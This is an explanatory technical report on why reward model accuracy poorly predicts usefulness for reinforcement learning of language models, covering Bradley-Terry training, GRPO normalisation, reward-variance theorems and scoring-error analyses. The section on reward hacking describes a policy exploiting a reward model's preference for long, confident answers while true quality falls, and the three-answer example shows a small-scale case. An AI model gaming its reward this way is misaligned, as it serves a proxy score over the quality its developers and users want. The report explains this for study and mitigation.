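# Reward model accuracy and its usefulness as a reinforcement learning training signal

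## How reward models are scored and how they are used in training

A reward model is a program, usually built from a language model, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes its own answers and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When the scores are learned from human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT. The language model being trained is called the "policy", the term for anything that turns a situation into a probability distribution over actions, where the situation here is a prompt and the action is a whole answer.

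Testers usually compare reward models by accuracy. They take pairs of answers where they already know which is better, and count how often the reward model gives that one the higher score. Accuracy only imperfectly predicts the quality of the language model trained with the reward model, partly because accuracy depends on the order of the scores, while training also uses their sizes.

### From preference pairs to a score

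*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic recipe in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example conversations so that it answers questions. They then collect comparisons between answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, they run reinforcement learning against that reward model. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts in the second step and about 31,000 in the third.

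A comparison consists of a prompt, two answers, and a choice between them made by a person or another model. Both answers may be wrong, since the label records only which one was preferred. Annotators often also rate how strongly they prefer the chosen answer, for instance on a five-point scale, but most developers discard this rating and keep only the choice. Meta used the strength of preference in training its Llama 2 reward models but stopped doing so for Llama 3.

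To turn these choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that someone prefers answer $y_c$ to answer $y_r$ on prompt $x$ at

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Training then minimises the loss

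$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

If the two scores are equal, the predicted preference for the chosen answer is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 1 point higher, the predicted preference is 73% and the loss is 0.31; if it scores 3 points higher, they are 95% and 0.05. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. The difference is the reward model's estimate of how lopsided the preference would be.

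Developers build a reward model by adding a small layer to a language model. The layer converts the model's internal state at the last token of the answer into a single number.

### What accuracy measures

The definition needs two rewards. The ground-truth reward $r_G$ is the quality that developers want training to raise, which they can rarely observe directly. The proxy reward $r_{RM}$ is the score that training uses in its place. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define accuracy on a prompt $x$ as

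$$\text{acc} = \mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\}\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\text{sign}(r_{RM}(x,y) - r_{RM}(x,y')) = \text{sign}(r_G(x,y) - r_G(x,y'))\big]\Big].$$

A reward model's accuracy is the share of answer pairs, drawn from some collection $\mathcal{D}$, on which it agrees with the ground truth about which answer is better. The sign function keeps only the direction of each difference in reward.

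Suppose a policy gives three answers to a prompt, one good, one middling and one bad. Reward model A scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, B scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, and C scores them 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. All three models have 100% accuracy on this prompt, as would any other model that ranked the answers in the same order.

Under this definition, a tied score counts as an error unless the two answers are equally good, because the sign of zero is zero. A pass/fail grader therefore loses accuracy on every pair of unequal answers that it gives the same mark, even if it never ranks a worse answer above a better one.

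### What training does with the scores

PPO, RLOO and GRPO, the common training algorithms, all belong to the policy gradient family. The policy writes one or more answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \propto A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The second factor is the direction that makes answer $y$ more likely. The first factor, the advantage, determines how far to move in that direction. If the advantage is negative, the move is in the opposite direction and makes the answer less likely.

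In its simplest form the advantage is the answer's score minus the average for the same prompt. Without the subtraction, a reward model that gave only positive scores would push up every answer the policy happened to write, bad ones included, and the useful signal would come only from pushing some harder than others. The algorithms differ mainly in where they get the average. RLOO takes the mean score of the other answers to the prompt. PPO trains a second network to predict the expected reward, and it also caps how much credit one update can take for changing an answer's probability. GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, draws a group of $G$ answers and divides by the group's standard deviation as well:

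$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

For the three reward models above, the advantages come out as follows.

| | Good answer | Middling answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, score minus mean | +0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| B, score minus mean | +0.01 | 0 | −0.01 |
| C, score minus mean | +0.50 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| A, GRPO | +1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| B, GRPO | +1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
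| C, GRPO | +1.40 | −0.56 | −0.84 |

With plain subtraction, B moves the policy only a fortieth as much as A, although the two rank the answers identically. B has lower reward variance, which is the spread of a reward model's scores over the answers the current policy is likely to give. GRPO's division removes this difference in scale, so A and B provide the same training signal on this prompt. It doesn't change the relative spacing of the scores, so GRPO still pushes the middling answer down under C but leaves it where it is under A.

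Dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges the advantage of a rare success or failure. If four of eight answers are right and answers are scored 1 or 0, each right answer gets an advantage of 1. If only one is right, it gets 2.65. Lambert reports that Liu and colleagues consider this a bias towards prompts where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, and that they drop the division in their variant, Dr. GRPO. He replies that a lone success on a hard prompt may be exactly what the policy most needs to learn from. The division also amplifies noise. If eight equally good answers get scores that differ by a hundredth, their advantages can be as large as if the differences were real and large. If all eight scores are the same, every advantage is zero with or without the division, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

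### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

Policy gradient raises the proxy reward, whether or not the ground-truth reward also rises. Reward hacking, or overoptimization, occurs when the proxy reward rises while the ground-truth reward falls. Suppose annotators tended to choose the longer and more confident of two answers because it was usually better. The reward model learns to score length and confidence highly. Early in training this helps, since many of the policy's short, hesitant answers are poor. Later the policy learns that four confident paragraphs score higher than one correct sentence, and from then on its score rises while its answers get worse. This is different from overfitting, because the policy also earns higher scores on new prompts. The answers get worse because the policy is optimizing the wrong target.

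The standard protection is to charge the policy for moving away from where it started. With the penalty, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_{RM}(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before reinforcement learning and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the new policy's answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows large when the new policy often gives answers that the old one would hardly ever have given. A statistical survey that happens to share its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), adds that the penalty helps to stabilise learning when the reward model is noisy or misspecified.

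The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily distance is penalized relative to reward, so the size of the scores matters here too. Doubling every score has the same effect on the best attainable policy as halving $\beta$, and neither change affects the reward model's accuracy. According to Lambert, many developers who train models to reason on problems with checkable answers now switch the penalty off.

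### Best-of-N needs only the order

There is a way to use a reward model without training anything. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes $N$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score:

$$y^* = y_{j^*}, \qquad j^* = \arg\max_{j \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r_{RM}(x, y_j).$$

Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. Reward models A, B and C all give the same answer the highest score, so they lead to the same output, whether that answer leads by 0.4 or by 0.01. Errors in ranking the other answers don't affect the output either, as long as the best answer still comes first. Accuracy is therefore a better measure for best-of-N than for policy gradient, though it still counts those harmless errors. In rejection sampling, developers select the top answers in the same way and then fine-tune the model to imitate them.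 This changes the policy, as policy gradient does, but in the simplest version only the order of the scores affects the change.

### Judges and verifiers

Learned scalar models are one of several sources of reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes them from generative models, which express an assessment in text or token probabilities, and from rule-based rewards such as exact answer matching.

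A judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to assess answers. It may choose between two answers or grade one on a scale, such as 1 to 10, and a short program turns the verdict into a reward. Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt that requests five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. Five of its ten criteria are hard rules, such as naming exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, and the other five are softer principles, such as engaging language. Other rubrics assign points, such as up to 5 for an essential fact, and deduct one or two for a common mistake. The simplest way to get a reward from such a rubric is to divide the points earned by the points available.

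A verifier checks whether an answer is right or wrong using a rule, a reference answer or a test suite. It suits mathematics, where a program can compare the final result with the known one, and code, where a program can run the tests. The policy usually receives the resulting reward once, for the finished answer, and gets no credit for sound intermediate steps.

These sources differ in how finely they can grade. A scalar reward model can give almost every answer its own score. A rubric of ten equally weighted yes-or-no criteria allows eleven scores, a judge using a ten-point scale allows ten, and a verifier allows two. When a judge or verifier marks single answers right or wrong, its accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, not the share of pairs ordered correctly.

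### How benchmarks test accuracy

The older format presents two answers, one known to be better, so guessing yields 50% accuracy. *RTLC* (2026), a paper on prompting judges, uses 350 such pairs from the benchmark JudgeBench, each for a different prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, and the labels come from external verification rather than popular vote. Judges may favour whichever answer comes first, so *LegalRewardBench* (2026), which tests both scalar reward models and judges on legal questions, shows the judges each pair in both orders and averages the results.

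*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses one right answer and three wrong ones per item, which lowers the chance score to 25%. In one item, the user asks for the root meaning of "politics" with an emoji at the end of every sentence, and only one of the four answers follows the instruction. A reward model that preferred the right answer to any given wrong one 80% of the time would solve only about 51% of such items if its errors were independent, so scores from two-answer and four-answer tests are not directly comparable.

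Coarse graders again produce ties. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) has a judge score each of the four answers from 1 to 10, and breaks ties conservatively so the judge gains nothing from them. The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 does measure the gaps between scores. It contains questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and a reward model earns credit for scoring right and wrong answers further apart than the right answers are from one another.

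RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, with answers from 20 different models and from human writers. Using the same fixed collection for every reward model makes comparison fair. But during training, a reward model scores only the current policy's answers to the training prompts, and Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy measured on other material may mislead. Answers from 20 models may include many pairs in which one is plainly worse, whereas eight answers from one policy to the same prompt can be much more alike. The policy's answers also change as it learns.

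## Proofs about score spread and the speed of training

Policy gradient depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order, so Razin and colleagues could prove limits on the speed of training that hold however accurate the reward model is. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers a policy usually writes, training is slow, even when the reward model ranks them all correctly.

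### Reward variance

The quantity in their proofs is the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt:

$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_{RM}(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r_{RM}(x,y)-r_{RM}(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

The right-hand side is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn independently from the policy. A large difference between two answers that the policy almost never writes therefore adds almost nothing. Reward variance depends on the reward model, the policy and the prompt, so no benchmark with a fixed set of answers can measure it for every policy.

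For a verifier that gives 1 or 0, the variance of the scores is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the policy's answers that pass. The variance peaks at 0.25 when half pass and falls to zero when all or none do. Multiplying every score by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$, so the variances of two reward models are comparable only when their scores are on a common scale.

### Why low variance flattens the gradient

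Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved the result on which the later theorems rest. Let $V(x;\theta)$ be the policy's average score on prompt $x$, with scores between −1 and 1. Then

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,J\cdot \text{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]^{1/3},$$

where $L$ is the length of the answers in tokens and $J$ measures how strongly the network's next-token scores respond to a change in its parameters. As the variance goes to zero, so does the gradient.

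The gradient is an average over answers, in which each answer contributes its score's distance from the mean times the direction that makes the answer more likely. The proof splits the answers into those that score within a cutoff $c$ of the mean and those that score further away. The near answers together contribute at most $2LJc$, because their distances are small. The far answers may have large distances, but Chebyshev's inequality limits their total probability to $\text{Var}/c^2$, and so their contribution to $4LJ\,\text{Var}/c^2$. Setting $c=\text{Var}^{1/3}$ makes the two parts add up to the bound, $6LJ\,\text{Var}^{1/3}$. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter proof using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with a bound proportional to $\text{Var}^{1/2}$, which is tighter when the variance is small.

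The bound does not depend on the average score, so a policy gets little gradient when its answers all score the same, even if they are all bad. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because it pushes the policy towards a reference answer, even one the policy would not have written.

Reinforcement learning can be slow on such prompts even when it doesn't rely on the policy sampling a good answer. Razin and colleagues showed this with small classification tasks, where they could compute the exact gradient by checking the reward of every label. They first trained the models to spread their probability over wrong labels for some of the inputs. Reinforcement learning still made very slow progress on those inputs, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward. For a simple linear model, they also proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as $1/\text{std}^2$,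 where std is the standard deviation of the scores at the start, while the time for supervised training grows only as $\ln(1/\text{std})$. At a standard deviation of 0.01, these expressions are 10,000 and about 4.6.

A larger learning rate doesn't solve the problem, and neither does Adam, the usual optimizer, which adjusts the size of its steps to the size of the gradients. Both act on the gradient of a whole batch. When a batch mixes high-variance and low-variance prompts, the high-variance ones still determine nearly all of the update. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, default training reached a reward of 0.10, and learning rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.05. Adding a supervised phase before reinforcement learning raised the reward to 0.54. A supervised phase with 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the steps reached 96% of that reward.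 The models were small (GPT-2 and T5-base), and none of the rewards came from human preferences.

### From a small gradient to a slow run

A small gradient at the start doesn't by itself prove that training will be slow, since the gradient might grow quickly after a few steps. In their 2025 paper, Razin and colleagues showed that it can't. They bounded the growth of the variance (strictly, the variance of the score after the KL penalty, which is the same thing at the start of training) by a constant times its own 4/3 power:

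$$\frac{d}{dt}\text{Var} \;\le\; 24\,L^2J^2\,\text{Var}^{4/3}.$$

A quantity that obeys this inequality and starts close to zero stays close to zero for a time proportional to its starting value raised to the power −1/3. The parameters barely move during that time, so the policy's answers barely change.

Their first theorem follows. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time until the average reward on a prompt has risen by $\gamma$. Then

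$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{C}{\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{0}(\cdot\mid x)}[r_{RM}(x,y)]\big]^{1/3}},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, the average runs over the training prompts, and $C$ depends on $\gamma$, $L$, $J$ and the KL coefficient. The bound holds for the proxy reward, the ground-truth reward and any other reward one might measure.

The theorem gives only a minimum training time. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises that minimum tenfold, but the minimum is tiny for a real language model because $C$ has $8L^2J^2$ in its denominator, and for answers of 1,000 tokens $8L^2$ alone is 8 million. The actual slowdown can also be larger than the theorem guarantees. With no KL penalty, dividing every score by 10 makes the same run take exactly ten times as long but raises the minimum by a factor of only 4.6. Another weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that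 $J$ can grow as a neural network trains, which could in principle make up for low variance.

### A perfect ranking can teach slowly

The second theorem compares two reward models on the same prompt. For any starting policy $\pi_0$, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the ground-truth reward takes arbitrarily long to rise by $\gamma$. There is also one that ranks almost every pair of answers incorrectly but achieves the same rise in time of order $1/\pi_0(y^*\mid x)$, where $y^*$ is some answer good enough to meet the target.

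The slow model is easy to build. It ranks the answers correctly but gives all the likely ones nearly equal scores. Moving those scores closer together makes the variance as small as one likes, and by the first theorem, training is then slow.

The fast model gives $y^*$ a high score and every other answer a much lower one, and ranks those others in exactly the wrong order. It is right only about pairs that include $y^*$, which make up $2/|\mathcal{Y}|$ of all pairs when there are $|\mathcal{Y}|$ possible answers. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy is 0.2%. Training still succeeds because the policy moves its probability onto $y^*$, and the order of the other answers hardly matters. But the starting policy must sometimes produce $y^*$, and the guaranteed training time is longer when it does so more rarely.

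The theorem shows that such reward models exist, but doesn't suggest that accurate reward models are usually slow. Razin and colleagues prove a general version in which the two accuracies can take almost any values, so at nearly every level of accuracy, some reward models train the policy quickly and others slowly. The theorem also concerns only the time to reach a fixed gain. An inaccurate reward model can reach that gain sooner and later cause reward hacking, so they still consider accuracy desirable.

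### Different policies need different reward models

Suppose two methods solve a problem equally well. One reward model gives a high score only to the first method, and another gives a high score only to the second. A policy that often uses the first method and almost never the second will learn quickly from the first reward model. The second reward model gives nearly all of the policy's answers the same low score, so the policy learns very little from it. The reverse is true for a policy with the opposite habits.

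In the construction behind the third theorem, if a policy writes a reward model's favoured answer less than once in $T^2$ attempts, the time to reach the target with that reward model grows at least in proportion to $T$. With the better-matched reward model, the time doesn't depend on $T$. Both groups of policies start with the same average ground-truth reward, so the difference can't come from one group being more capable. A leaderboard with a single ranking of reward models therefore can't be right for every policy.

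### What the proofs assume

All three theorems treat training as a continuous flow, the limit of very small learning rates, and assume the exact gradient, computed over every possible answer. Real training estimates the gradient from a handful of answers. The first theorem covers any language model that chooses its tokens through a softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. The second and third theorems also show that some runs are fast, which is much harder to prove, so they assume a tabular policy, which has one trainable number, or logit, for every complete answer to every prompt. With such a policy, what is learned about one answer doesn't carry over to similar answers. The guarantees of fast training also require a small KL coefficient.

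These are strong simplifications, but the main prediction held when Razin and colleagues trained real language models. The ground-truth reward rose more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores were squeezed into a narrow range than with several less accurate ones.

### An example with three answers

An example invented for this report illustrates the trade-off. A policy gives three answers to a prompt with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their true values are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the average true reward starts at 0.35. Two reward models, A and B (unrelated to the A, B and C discussed earlier), score the answers. A scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 and ranks all three pairs correctly. B scores them 0, 1 and 0.9 and ranks two of the three pairs correctly, because it swaps the best and middle answers.

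With one trainable logit per answer and no KL penalty, the flow changes the logit of answer $i$ at the rate $p_i(r_i-\bar r)$, where $p_i$ is the answer's probability, $r_i$ its score and $\bar r$ the average score. If $g_i$ is its true value and $\bar g$ the average true value, the true reward rises at the rate

$$\sum_i p_i^2\,(g_i-\bar g)(r_i-\bar r).$$

| | A | A, stretched 50-fold | B |
|---|---|---|---|
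| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | 0.00006 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Initial rise in true reward | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.060 |
| Initial rise after dividing scores by their standard deviation | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.125 |
| True value of the answer the policy ends on | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

B starts about 60 times faster than A. Most of its lead comes from pushing down the worst answer, which holds half the probability. This accounts for 0.042 of the 0.060. B's one mistake, in ranking the two better answers, does little harm at this stage.

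Stretching A's scores 50-fold spaces them exactly like the true values, so the middle column also shows the effect of training on the ground truth. B still starts slightly faster, but the stretched A overtakes it when the true reward is a little below 0.5. Under B, the true reward rises to about 0.56 and then falls back towards 0.5 as the middling answer displaces the best one, which is a small-scale example of reward hacking. The unstretched A follows the same path as the stretched A at a fiftieth of the speed, so by the time B peaks, A has raised the true reward only from 0.35 to about 0.36. A developer would therefore do better with B when stopping early and with A in a very long run.

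Best-of-N sampling has no such trade-off. If the policy writes four answers and the reward model picks one, the average true value of the pick is 0.76 under A and 0.56 under B, and stretching A's scores does not change its picks. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, because it always picks the candidate with the highest ground-truth reward.

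### Does normalising the scores remove the problem?

A's slower training depends on the small scale of its scores. GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, which in the example is enough to put A slightly ahead of B from the first step. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per prompt, the smallest possible group, this division leaves only the sign of the score difference, so the size of the gap has no effect. In the three-answer example, the true reward then initially rises at 0.069 under A and 0.058 under B.

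The objection is right about A. The theorems describe training on the raw scores. If the scores are exact and the algorithm rescales them for each prompt, reducing their spread does no harm, and the more accurate reward model can do better from the start.

Multiplying all rewards by the same constant achieves little. Prompts with low reward variance still contribute less to the update than others in the batch, and Adam nearly cancels the constant when there is no KL penalty. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that scaling up the rewards didn't change their results. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each prompt's group, however, makes the prompts' contributions more even. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes this as an adaptive step size, because it produces larger steps where the scores vary less.

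Even this division can't help when scores tie, as A's would if A rounded them to one decimal place. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports both the division's effect and this limit in agents trained with GRPO and an extra reward for predictions. Changing the extra reward's weight over a tenfold range made no consistent difference to its size after normalisation, and training collapsed at every weight. Once the extra reward stopped varying within a group, it contributed nothing.

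Noise is the more common difficulty. A wide spread of scores makes a reward model's rankings less sensitive to noise, but normalisation can't add this protection afterwards because it enlarges the noise along with the signal. If each of A's scores has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, A puts neighbouring answers in the wrong order 24% of the time, both before and after normalisation. With errors of 0.03, it ranks only about 62% of pairs correctly, which is worse than B, whose wider gaps between scores make errors of that size almost harmless.

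Two papers report this problem in training. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) used rewards estimated by sampling, with a sampling variance of about 0.00001. When all the answers to a query were equally good, dividing by the standard deviation raised this variance to 1. Removing the division, while still subtracting the group's average, improved training substantially. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise and concludes that the division helps when scores are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. Removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers with a Bradley-Terry-style reward model, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards.

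Dropping the division also has risks. *GDPO* (2026) trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the correct output format. Without the division, accuracy hardly changed (29% against 30%), but the share of correctly formatted outputs fell from 76% to zero. The right choice seems to depend on how noisy the scores are and how many rewards the developers combine.

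Rescaling also can't help when a reward model separates only answers that the policy doesn't write. In the example of the two solution methods, if a policy never writes the favoured method, the scores within each of its groups will be equal, however the algorithm scales them. B clearly separates the two better answers but puts them in the wrong order, so stretching its scores would only make that error larger.

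### Choosing prompts by reward variance

If a prompt produces almost no spread, developers can also leave it out and spend the update on prompts that do. Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMR1*, offer a theoretical reason to prefer high-variance prompts. Their variance–progress theorem says that one small gradient step of size $\eta$ on prompt $x$ raises the expected reward by at least

$$\frac{\eta\,c_{\min}}{4}\,\text{Var}_{y}\big[R(x,y)\big].$$

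This guarantee of progress under high variance assumes that the squared gradient is at least $c_{\min}$ times the variance. That assumption is most of what one would want to prove in a converse to Razin and colleagues' result that low variance rules out progress. The constant can also be very small. In a tabular policy that spreads its probability evenly over $n$ answers, the squared gradient is exactly the variance divided by $n$, so with a million answers $c_{\min}$ can't exceed a millionth. The guaranteed progress is also in the reward used for training, which may differ from the ground truth.

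Leng and colleagues built a sampler on this idea for models that solve mathematical problems with images. It scores each prompt by combining $p(1-p)$ with a measure of how varied the policy's answers are. Half of each batch is drawn in proportion to this score, and the rest is drawn at random so that training still covers the whole dataset. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the average over five benchmarks rose from 51.8 with plain GRPO to 52.9. This gain looks fragile, because only 4 of the 15 other settings they tested beat 51.8, though most of those runs used fewer answers to estimate each prompt's score. Choosing prompts by $p(1-p)$ alone gave 51.2.

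*RAGEN-2* gives stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues trained language models as agents on puzzles, navigation and mathematics, and measured how much each part of the training objective contributed to the gradient. The reward's contribution grew with a prompt's reward variance. The KL penalty and a term that encourages varied output contributed the same amount on all prompts, so they dominated the update on low-variance prompts. Their filter ranks the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90%. With PPO, the filter raised average success on four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. The gain was 3.7 points with GRPO and 0.8 points with Dr. GRPO.

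They also ran a direct test on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, by sorting the prompts by variance and training four models on one quarter each. The two high-variance quarters led to success rates of 21.1% and 19.5%, and the two low-variance quarters to 10.7% and 11.0%. Since each model had the same amount of data, this is good evidence that the variance of the prompts, or something closely tied to it, affects learning. But filtering lowered success by 5 points on the navigation game FrozenLake with GRPO, where all prompts had similar variance. When the researchers made the game's outcomes almost entirely random, the benefit of filtering disappeared, because the variance then came mostly from luck.

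Another option is to change the prompts. Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, trained a small model to follow instructions, with a larger model judging its answers against rubrics. Before each pass through the data, the larger model compares two of the small model's answers to each prompt. If it can't distinguish their quality, it adds a requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the rubric. The small model averaged 51.96 on three benchmarks when trained this way, compared with 50.51 when trained on the original prompts. The benchmarks mostly test whether a model can satisfy many requirements at once, and the added requirements train that same skill.

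Kim and colleagues also tried choosing the prompts by measured variance, adding requirements wherever the standard deviation of the scores fell below 3 on a 100-point scale. On a slightly different average, this gave 42.54, against 43.19 for the pairwise comparison and 42.82 for choosing prompts at random, so measured variance did no better than chance. This may be because a judge's scores vary for reasons other than quality, so the spread can be wide even on prompts from which the model can learn nothing more.

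One of their examples shows how an added requirement can create score spread of doubtful value. The original prompt asked for a friendly email reminding an employee that company policy requires a doctor's note, and every answer scored 100. The tutor added a requirement to name the specific policy, and the standard deviation rose from 0 to 14.9. An answer that cited the placeholder "[Company Policy Name]" still scored 100, while one that told the employee to consult a supervisor scored 60.

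## Proofs about which scoring errors do damage

Accuracy counts every misranked pair equally. But in policy gradient training, an answer affects the policy in proportion to how often the policy generates it and how far its score is from the policy's average, so some errors matter much more than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies scoring errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by how they affect the increase in ground-truth reward.

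### Errors with little effect

Their proofs cover a single prompt with a finite list of possible answers. The policy is a "linear softmax policy", meaning that each answer has a fixed feature vector and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the policy's parameters. As in Razin and colleagues' proofs, training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, here with no KL penalty. When the feature vectors all have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, the policy behaves like the tabular policy described earlier, and each answer's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage.

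An error is usually benign if the answer's score is below the starting average. The average never falls during this kind of training, so the answer always has a negative advantage and keeps becoming less likely. For example, if the average starts at 0, a bad answer that should score −1 but scores −0.5 becomes less likely either way. The exception is an error that puts the best answer's score below the starting average, because training then makes that answer less likely.

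Errors on answers that the policy almost never gives are also benign, because an answer's effect on the policy shrinks with its probability. Shang and colleagues prove that two reward models that differ only on such answers produce nearly the same policy up to a given time, but the proof covers only short runs. Suppose the errors have size 1 and the two policies may differ by at most 0.01 in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. The proof then requires the misjudged answers to start with a combined probability below about one in a million for a run of length 1, and below one in 24 billion for a run of length 2.

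These results suggest a version of accuracy that doesn't penalize errors below the policy's average score. In the accompanying experiments, it usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, though still weakly.

### How a mediocre answer stalls training

The best-known harmful error is scoring a bad answer above the best one, which leads to reward hacking. An answer can also do harm when it scores below the best answer, even if its score is correct.

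In an example from Shang and colleagues, the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre answer 0.8, and three bad answers −1 each. The policy starts with probabilities of 0.05 for the best answer, 0.5 for the mediocre one and 0.15 for each bad one, so its average reward is 0. With correct scores, each answer's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average). That rate is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for the best answer and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer's logit rises eight times as fast because the policy writes that answer ten times as often, and the best answer's probability therefore falls. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the policy hardly changes, because the best answer's remaining advantage of 0.2 is multiplied by its tiny probability.

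Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The average score starts at −0.9, the best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.095, and every other logit falls, so the best answer gains probability from the start. Solving the equations numerically gives the following ground-truth rewards, where one unit of time equals ten training steps at the paper's learning rate.

| Training time | Correct scores | Mediocre answer scored −1 |
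|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| 12 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

The policy reaches 0.9 at about time 17 with the wrong score, compared with about time 34,000 with correct scores. Shang and colleagues call this kind of error beneficial, but the table shows that it does harm until time 12. The early harm occurs because the error drives the policy away from a decent answer before the best one has become common.

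The starting probabilities matter a lot. If the best answer starts at 0.15 instead of 0.05, with the bad answers' probabilities lowered to compensate, the policy trained on correct scores reaches 0.9 at about time 140.

Choosing the reward model with the higher initial reward variance would pick the wrong one here. The variance starts at 0.82 with correct scores and 0.19 with the error. Training with correct scores stalls later, when the policy settles on one answer and the variance falls to about 0.015 by time 100.

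### What the stalling theorem proves

The theorem compares training on the ground truth with training on a copy of it that gives the mediocre answer the lowest score. Let $p$ be the starting probability of the best answer. The time to get close to the maximum reward is at least of order $p^{-14/13}$ with the correct scores and at most of order $p^{-1}$ with the altered scores. The difference between the two times grows without limit as $p$ shrinks.

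In the proof, the best answer first loses probability until the probability of the mediocre answer is within about $p^{14/13}$ of 1. The gradient vanishes as a policy becomes certain of one answer, so moving away from the mediocre answer takes a time of at least the inverse of that distance. With the altered scores, every answer but the best has a negative advantage throughout training, and probability moves straight to the best one.

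The guaranteed slowdown grows without limit, but very slowly. The ratio of the two bounds grows only as $p^{-1/13}$, so $p$ must shrink by a factor of ten trillion for the ratio to rise tenfold. The formal conditions are also narrow. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best answer must start with a probability below about one in a million, and the bad answers must hold between 4% and 8% of the probability. The worked example is far outside that range and still stalls badly, so the effect also occurs where the theorem doesn't apply.

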